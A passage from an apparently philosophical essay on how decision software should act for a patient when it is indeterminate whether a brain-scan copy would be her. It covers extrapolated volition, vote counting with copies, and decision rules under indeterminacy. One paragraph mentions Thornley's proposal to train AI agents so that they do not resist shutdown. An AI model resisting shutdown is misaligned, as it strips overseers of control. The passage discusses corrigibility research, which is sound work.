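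That arrangement is workable, and the patient could sensibly agree to it, so the reply answers the charge of circularity. But an adviser who chooses a criterion for her settles her wish without discovering what it already implied, and another adviser with an equally good claim might settle it differently. The difference between settling and discovering would hardly matter if every adviser she would accept gave the same answer.

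### Rescuing "should"

According to Arbital, the word "should" also needs rescuing, so saying that the software should do what is right for the patient, whatever her possible selves would say, doesn't avoid the problem. Many people feel that rightness is a basic property of some acts, and that any intelligent being who knew about it would be moved to act accordingly. Physics contains no such property. But a hunter-gatherer who has never debated the matter isn't committed to that theory, so he loses nothing if "should" turns out to refer to something else.

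In Yudkowsky's view, "should" refers to extrapolated volition. When the patient asks "What should I do?", she is asking what she would want if she knew the facts, had considered the arguments, and had full self-knowledge and self-control. Arbital adds that her brain at the time she speaks fixes the meaning. If someone gave her a pill that made her want to murder people, murder would not become right, because "right", as she used it before the pill, referred to what the mind she had then would conclude.

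It seems circular to say that we *should* rescue "should". Arbital accepts that description but prefers "self-consistent". A confused person uses her ordinary sense of the word to decide that giving up on it would be a mistake. Once she has a clearer sense of it, she still approves of that decision. As with warmth, though, someone who had given up on the word could be just as stable.

If "should" refers to what the patient would want after informed reflection, and that reflection could reach either of two conclusions, then "Should I have the scan?" may have no answer. She can't appeal to a higher standard to choose between them, because on this view what she would want after reflection is itself the standard. A philosopher who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes can still say that one of the conclusions is mistaken, but would have to explain how anybody could tell which.

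### How many people is she?

Yudkowsky wanted to start the extrapolation with humanity as a whole, partly because starting with separate individuals would require the programmers to define an "individual" once and for all. He was worried about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to grow into a human adult, so acting on the infant's volition alone might turn it into something else. He would base the extrapolation on the billions of people who exist when it starts, and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round.

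Copying makes counting much harder. Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide whether every running copy of a person should have a full say in the town's affairs. Everyone cares equally, and the larger side wins. At first, 40 people are in favour and 60 are against. Nobody changes sides, but 20 of the supporters then have a destructive scan, and the clinic starts five copies of each, so there are now 100 copies and 20 supporters with their original brains. Meanwhile, 40 of the opponents merge their minds in groups of four, which leaves 10 merged minds and 20 unmerged opponents.

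| Who counts | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the original 100 people, once | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Each mind now running, once | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Copies share one vote, and a merged mind has one vote | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Each copy has a vote, and a merged mind has one for each of its members | 120 | 60 | 67% |

The town's decision depends entirely on which rule for counting votes it adopts beforehand. If only the original people count, they reject the proposal and the rule stands. If every running mind counts, they accept the proposal and the rule also stands. If copies share a vote and each merged mind has one, 57 per cent vote to replace that rule.

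Weighing the strength of people's wishes, as Yudkowsky intended, doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example, a strong minority outweighed a weak majority by 70 to 60. If fifteen members of the majority each made one copy and every copy counted fully, the majority would win by 75 to 70. Thinking alike isn't enough reason to count the copies as one, since two strangers who think alike normally count as two. Counting them as one relies on their being the same person, or at least on their having a common origin.

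Copying can also make a dangerous minority more powerful. In Nick Bostrom's *parliamentary model*, delegates bargain with one another. In the original version, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how much power this gives to anyone who sincerely wants to make others suffer. Suppose one person in 1,000 would create a hell that everyone else values at −100, while any of the others would create a world that they value at 1. If bargaining fails, the others' expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9. If the one person becomes ten running copies, each with a full vote, there are 1,009 minds and the expected value falls to (999 − 1,000)/1,009, slightly below zero. The others would then do better to give up everything they have in exchange for a guarantee of nothing worse than an empty world. In a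 note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

His plan to begin with the people who exist at the time has an advantage while nobody can copy a human mind, since it gives each human being one place and lets them decide about copies later. It doesn't cover AI systems that someone might want to include. A legal rule like the one Goldstein and Salib suggest could decide the result for those systems.

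The plan's outcome also depends on when the extrapolation starts. If it began the day before the clinic opened, the town would reject the proposal by 60 to 40. If it began a year later and included every mind then running, 80 per cent would be in favour. Anyone who knew that date in advance would have had a reason to visit the clinic before then.

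## How should a system act where the category gives no answer?

In an example from J. Robert G. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, you told Mary at a party that you would vote for her as party president, and you can't remember whether you actually promised. In a variant, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly sober enough to commit yourself nor clearly too drunk. A recording of the party might settle the first case, but it would add nothing to the second. (This Williams is not the Bernard Williams who imagined the machine that swaps two people's minds.)

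If survival is a further fact, the patient's software is missing a fact, as you are when you can't remember the promise. But it already has all the facts if Parfit is right that the question is empty. Williams points out that people who are merely uncertain can look for evidence and hope for a particular answer, and that both seem out of place once they know there is nothing to find.

Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, would deny that the two cases differ. On his view, called *epistemicism*, every vague word has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it lies, because it depends on how the whole community uses the word and would shift with tiny changes in usage. If he is right, a borderline case is another source of uncertainty, and the usual methods apply. The software would still have to decide whether the uncertainty is about facts or about what is valuable. Suppose an outcome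 is worth 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't, the software assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5, and another option is certain to be worth 0.8. If the uncertainty is about facts, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so the other option is better. If it is about what is valuable, Williams would leave it out of the average. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and the software can't determine which option it ought to take. Williams leans towards the factual reading but knows of no compelling argument either way.

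### One decision and several rules

Suppose the clinic's machines wear out after ten years, rather than the centuries imagined so far. The patient has two years left under ordinary care, while her disease destroys her brain. If the clinic scans her now, the copy will last ten years. If it scans her in a year, the damage will limit the copy to six. After two years there will be nothing left to scan. Each year of life that is hers counts as one unit, and we ignore any comfort she might take in leaving a copy.

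| Option | If the copy counts as her | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Scan now | 10 | 0 |
| Scan after a year | 7 | 1 |
| Ordinary care | 2 | 2 |

If everyone agreed that a working copy would be her, and the only doubt was whether the machine would work, few people would object to the software basing its choice on the probability p that it would. Scanning now would be worth 10p, scanning after a year 1 + 6p, and ordinary care 2. Care is best when p is below 1/6, the later scan when p is between 1/6 and 1/4, and the immediate scan when p is higher.

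If the machine is certain to work and the only question is whether the copy counts, p has to come from somewhere else. Giving the two definitions equal weight makes the immediate scan best, with 5 against 4 for the later scan and 2 for ordinary care. But someone could split the definition that excludes the copy into three, which require her brain, her body, or an unbroken stream of experience. If all four definitions then get equal weight, the two scans tie at 2.5. If four definitions exclude the copy and one counts it, the later scan is best, with 2.2 against 2 for each of the others. If nine exclude it and one counts it, ordinary care is best. The result depends on how finely someone divides the definitions, although nothing about the patient or the clinic has changed.

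The software could instead act only on rankings that hold under every admissible definition. Here there are none, so all three options remain open.

Guarding against the worst definition means choosing the option whose lowest value is highest. That option is ordinary care, even if the machine would run for a million years. Another cautious rule is to minimise the most she could lose by choosing wrongly. If she has ordinary care and the copy would have counted, she loses eight years. If she has the scan now and the copy doesn't count, she loses two. With the later scan, she could lose up to three. Under this rule, she should be scanned now.

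The patient could also have stipulated an answer while she was well, and the software would then use only one column.

| Rule | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| Weight the two definitions equally | Scan now |
| Give "the copy counts" a weight of 1/5 | Scan after a year |
| Require agreement among all definitions | No choice: all three options remain |
| Make the worst value as high as possible | Ordinary care |
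| Make the largest possible loss as small as possible | Scan now |
| Follow her stipulation that the copy counts | Scan now |
| Follow her stipulation that it does not | Ordinary care |

### Where could the weights come from?

In *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, Williams (2014) derives weights from degrees of psychological connection. He borrows the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's "Cabinet", a device that changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether they survive. Alpha, who cares only about herself, is about to enter it, and someone called Omega will come out. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha gives up a party now.

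Suppose Alpha's life before the Cabinet is worth s to her, Omega's life afterwards is worth g to whoever lives it, and the connection between them has strength d, from 0 to 1. If connection is what matters, as Parfit held, the whole prospect is worth s + dg to Alpha. If identity is what matters, it is worth s + Cg, where C is Alpha's confidence that Omega is her. Both views can be right only if C = d. Williams's figures for investing are s = −100, g = 200 and d = 0.7, so s + dg is 40. Refusing is worth −20, so she should invest.

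David Lewis had already suggested how identity could come in such degrees. On his account, two stages of a life belong to one person if the connection between them exceeds some threshold, and many thresholds are admissible. If these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a connection of 0.7 exceeds 70 per cent of them.

This would help with a patient whose memories were fading, but much less with the scan. The copy has all of her memories and character, so Lewis's thresholds would give it a weight of 1. People who deny that the copy is her do so because it lacks her brain or because of how it got her memories, and the strength of the connection doesn't measure either.

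Williams also shows that people can agree that a claim is true on 60 per cent of the admissible definitions and still disagree about how strongly to believe it. On some theories of indeterminacy they should reject the claim, on others they should accept it, and on others they should believe it to degree 0.6. On a fourth kind, it is indeterminate which belief is right. Rejecting the claim that the copy is her would lead to ordinary care, and accepting it would lead to an immediate scan.

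Williams doesn't use the same attitude for every case. In fission, each successor has an equal claim to be the original, so someone who matched her belief in survival to its degree would halve the value of a benefit to one of them. She would then refuse to give up a party worth 10 so that one successor could receive 15, because she would count the 15 as 7.5. On Parfit's view she should make the trade, because she is fully connected to that successor. To agree with Parfit, Williams needs the theory that recommends accepting the claim that she survives as that successor. Software that followed Williams would therefore have to know why survival was indeterminate before it could choose an attitude.

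### Choosing at random

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) takes the other approach, which lets choices vary instead of averaging across definitions. Williams supposes that identity is what matters, so Alpha should act on Omega's interests exactly when Omega is Alpha. If she always refused the broker, however large the prize, she would be treating Omega as someone else, and if she always accepted, as herself. If she accepted only above a certain prize, she would be relying on degrees of truth, which many philosophers reject. The remaining option is for her choices to vary, so that duplicates of Alpha would sometimes accept and sometimes refuse the same offer. Williams offers this argument as a reason to explore the idea, not as a proof.

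Under his rule, an option is permissible only if it is best under at least one admissible definition. The agent chooses among the permissible options at random, giving each a probability equal to the share of definitions under which it is best. If three in ten definitions counted the copy as the patient, the agent would have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the immediate scan and a 70 per cent chance of choosing ordinary care. It would never choose the later scan, because that isn't best under any definition.

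Williams accepts this result. In his own example, a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and doctors could choose excellent but expensive treatment, cheap and mediocre treatment, or none. If they were simply unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible compromise. If it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams's rule forbids the cheap treatment. It is hard to accept that the rule also forbids the later scan, which gives the patient at least one year whatever the truth about copies, and possibly seven. But someone who rejects all weights can't defend the scan by saying that it does well on average.

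Random choices can also conflict with each other. Alpha might invest, then accept half her money back to cancel the deal, which leaves her worse off than if she had never invested. If each choice were a coin flip, this would happen a quarter of the time. To prevent this, Williams has her set aside the definitions under which each choice was wrong after she makes it.

Adam Elga, a philosopher who commented on an earlier version, found a harder problem. To adapt it to the patient, suppose the clinic offers her a gift worth 0.1 for putting off the decision by an hour. If she expects to be equally likely to choose the immediate scan or ordinary care then, waiting is worth 6.1 if the copy counts and 1.1 if it doesn't. If she chose now, her best option would be worth 10 if the copy counts and 2 if it doesn't, so waiting is not best under either definition. The rule therefore forbids her to take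 the gift, even though both options would still be open after the hour.

One of Williams's replies is to evaluate complete plans instead of single steps, since the best plan under either definition begins with waiting. His more ambitious reply is that choosing involves making up one's mind. A rational patient would be certain to choose the scan later under the definition that counts the copy, and certain to choose care under the other. Waiting is then worth 10.1 under the first definition and 2.1 under the second, more than any other option in each case. On this account, choosing the scan also means coming to believe that the copy will be her, although she knows that the belief is arbitrary. Tossing a coin for the same gift would be worth only 6.1 or 1.1, so the rule forbids the toss, even though it leads to the same outcomes with the same chances as waiting.

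This preference for making up one's own mind is hard to apply to software. A program that chooses randomly draws a random number, which is much like tossing a coin. A program that made up its mind about the copy would be settling its own belief rather than the patient's. She might accept an arbitrary decision because she made it, but that gives her no reason to accept one made by a machine.

Williams extends the approach to conflicts between values in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. If Williams is right, a patient torn between her attachments to her brain and to her memories is in the same position as a patient whose word "me" is vague. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that conflicts between values are cases of indeterminacy.

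Some designers want an agent to have gaps in its preferences. In 2025, Elliott Thornley, who devised the policy for avoiding money pumps, proposed training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. This is meant to keep them from resisting shutdown. But an agent that treated the patient's lifespan as it treated its own running time would have no preference between curing her and letting her die.

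### Does doubt about the self extend to everyone?

The forum essay *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* argues that doubt about the self gives even selfish people a reason to care about everyone. LessWrong rejected the essay by automated notice for relying on a language model. Its writer calls it speculative and says ChatGPT did some of the editing. The argument can still be tested on the patient's case.

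The essay reduces the possible views of the self to *closed individualism*, in which each person is a separate subject of experience, and *open individualism*, in which there is in some sense one subject in everybody. Nobody can tell from the inside which is true, so a rational agent should give both some probability. Other people's future pain might then be yours. The essay holds that extreme exploitation is therefore irrational even for an egoist, though it doesn't conclude that everyone should be a saint.

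Suppose the patient gives open individualism a probability of 1 per cent, and a treatment would give her one more year but take a day of life from each of a thousand strangers. Together they would lose about 2.7 years, and 1 per cent of that is 0.027 years, so the treatment is still in her self-interest. If it took a day from each of a million strangers, 1 per cent of their loss would be about 27 years, and she should refuse. The conclusion about extreme cases therefore follows if she gives open individualism that 1 per cent.

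The weak point is the 1 per cent. The essay accepts that identity is nothing beyond physical and psychological facts. If so, someone who knows those facts may have nothing left to be uncertain about, and the 1 per cent would then be a weight that somebody chose rather than a probability. People disagree about whether the copy would be the patient, but a stranger, such as the woman in the next bed, is not a borderline case, because every ordinary definition of survival excludes her. The essay also argues that nobody can be certain that experience will end, because nobody can experience their own absence. But people can have excellent evidence for things they will never observe, such as what will happen after their funerals.

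Open individualism also can't help the software choose how to act on the patient's wish for her consciousness to persist. If there is only one subject, her consciousness persists and her wish is satisfied as long as anyone is conscious, whether the software scans her, cares for her or lets her die. That possibility adds the same value to every option, so it can't change their ranking. Open individualism might affect a wish to avoid pain, by extending it to strangers.

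### Acting only on clear cases

Arbital describes a *conservative concept* as a simple boundary that includes the known examples and as little else as possible. A machine that has to make burritos would make ones similar to those people had shown it, instead of a strange object that barely qualified. With a conservative concept of survival, the patient's software would choose ordinary care and refuse both scans.

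Suppose a haemorrhage will kill her tonight unless the clinic scans her. The scan is worth 10 if the copy counts as her and 0 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way. Giving any positive weight to the possibility that the copy counts favours the scan, and no definition makes the scan the worse option. Software that acted only on clear instances of survival would still refuse, and she would certainly die. For cases with no clearly good option, a designer could add a fallback rule to choose the option that is better under some definitions and worse under none. The software would then accept the scan tonight, but in the original case it would keep her in ordinary care.

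Stuart Armstrong has advised that systems should by default avoid situations that are both ambiguous and far from familiar ones. This works best if the software starts early, when it could spend the patient's money on treating her disease so that nobody ever has to decide about a scan. It helps less once her illness has brought her to the clinic, where avoiding the ambiguous option means accepting her death within two years. Distance from the familiar is also hard to measure. In gradual uploading, no single replacement would take her far from a familiar situation, but together the replacements would leave none of her original brain.

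Armstrong has also worked on extending concepts to new cases, which he calls *concept extrapolation*. Features that always occurred together in training may later occur separately, as living brains and memories do in the scan. The system should detect this, work out several ways of extending its concept, and then act cautiously or ask for guidance. This could prevent it from confidently adopting whichever rule its training favoured. In the worked case, the system would produce the two columns of the table. Someone would still have to choose between them, or the system would need a rule for acting without a choice.

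### Asking her, and keeping the choice open

Suppose the doctors could wake the patient for an hour, but doing so would shorten her remaining life. If she were merely uncertain about a fact, the software could calculate how much her answer would be worth. If the probability that the copy counts is 1/5, the software's best option without asking is the later scan, worth 2.2. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose the immediate scan one time in five and ordinary care otherwise, which is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. Waking her would therefore be worthwhile if it shortened her life by less than 1.4 years.

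If there is no fact to learn, this calculation doesn't apply. Her answer would be a decision, and it would matter because she has the authority to make it. But the software's wording could influence her decision, as Bernard Williams's two stories about one machine suggest. The software could describe the scan to her once as a move and once as a death, and act only if she gave the same answer both times, though she might die while still undecided. Asking her daughter instead would avoid waking her, but the daughter would be choosing a definition for someone else.

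The software could also try to keep the decision reversible. Waiting seems safer because the scan destroys the brain, while ordinary care leaves the scan available for a while, but the disease would progress in the meantime, and within a year the copy's possible life would fall from ten years to six. The clinic might promise to undo the scan later by growing a new brain from the copy's data. Whether that would bring the patient back is the original question again, so people who think the scan kills her won't regard the scan as reversible.

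The patient could have avoided some of these problems by writing in advance, "Count the copy as me." The software would then have had a definite instruction in both situations. But she would have been deciding about an experience she had never had, and the software could have influenced this answer too. If her concept left the question open, her signature would show what she authorised, but it would not make the copy's future any more or less her own.

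She could have given the software a rule for acting instead of a definition, such as "Don't scan me unless I would otherwise die that day." The software would then give her ordinary care in the original case and accept the scan on the night of the haemorrhage, without having to decide whether the copy was her. If the copy would have counted as her, she loses eight years by following this rule in the original case. The rule also doesn't cover what to do if the clinic offers to make two copies.
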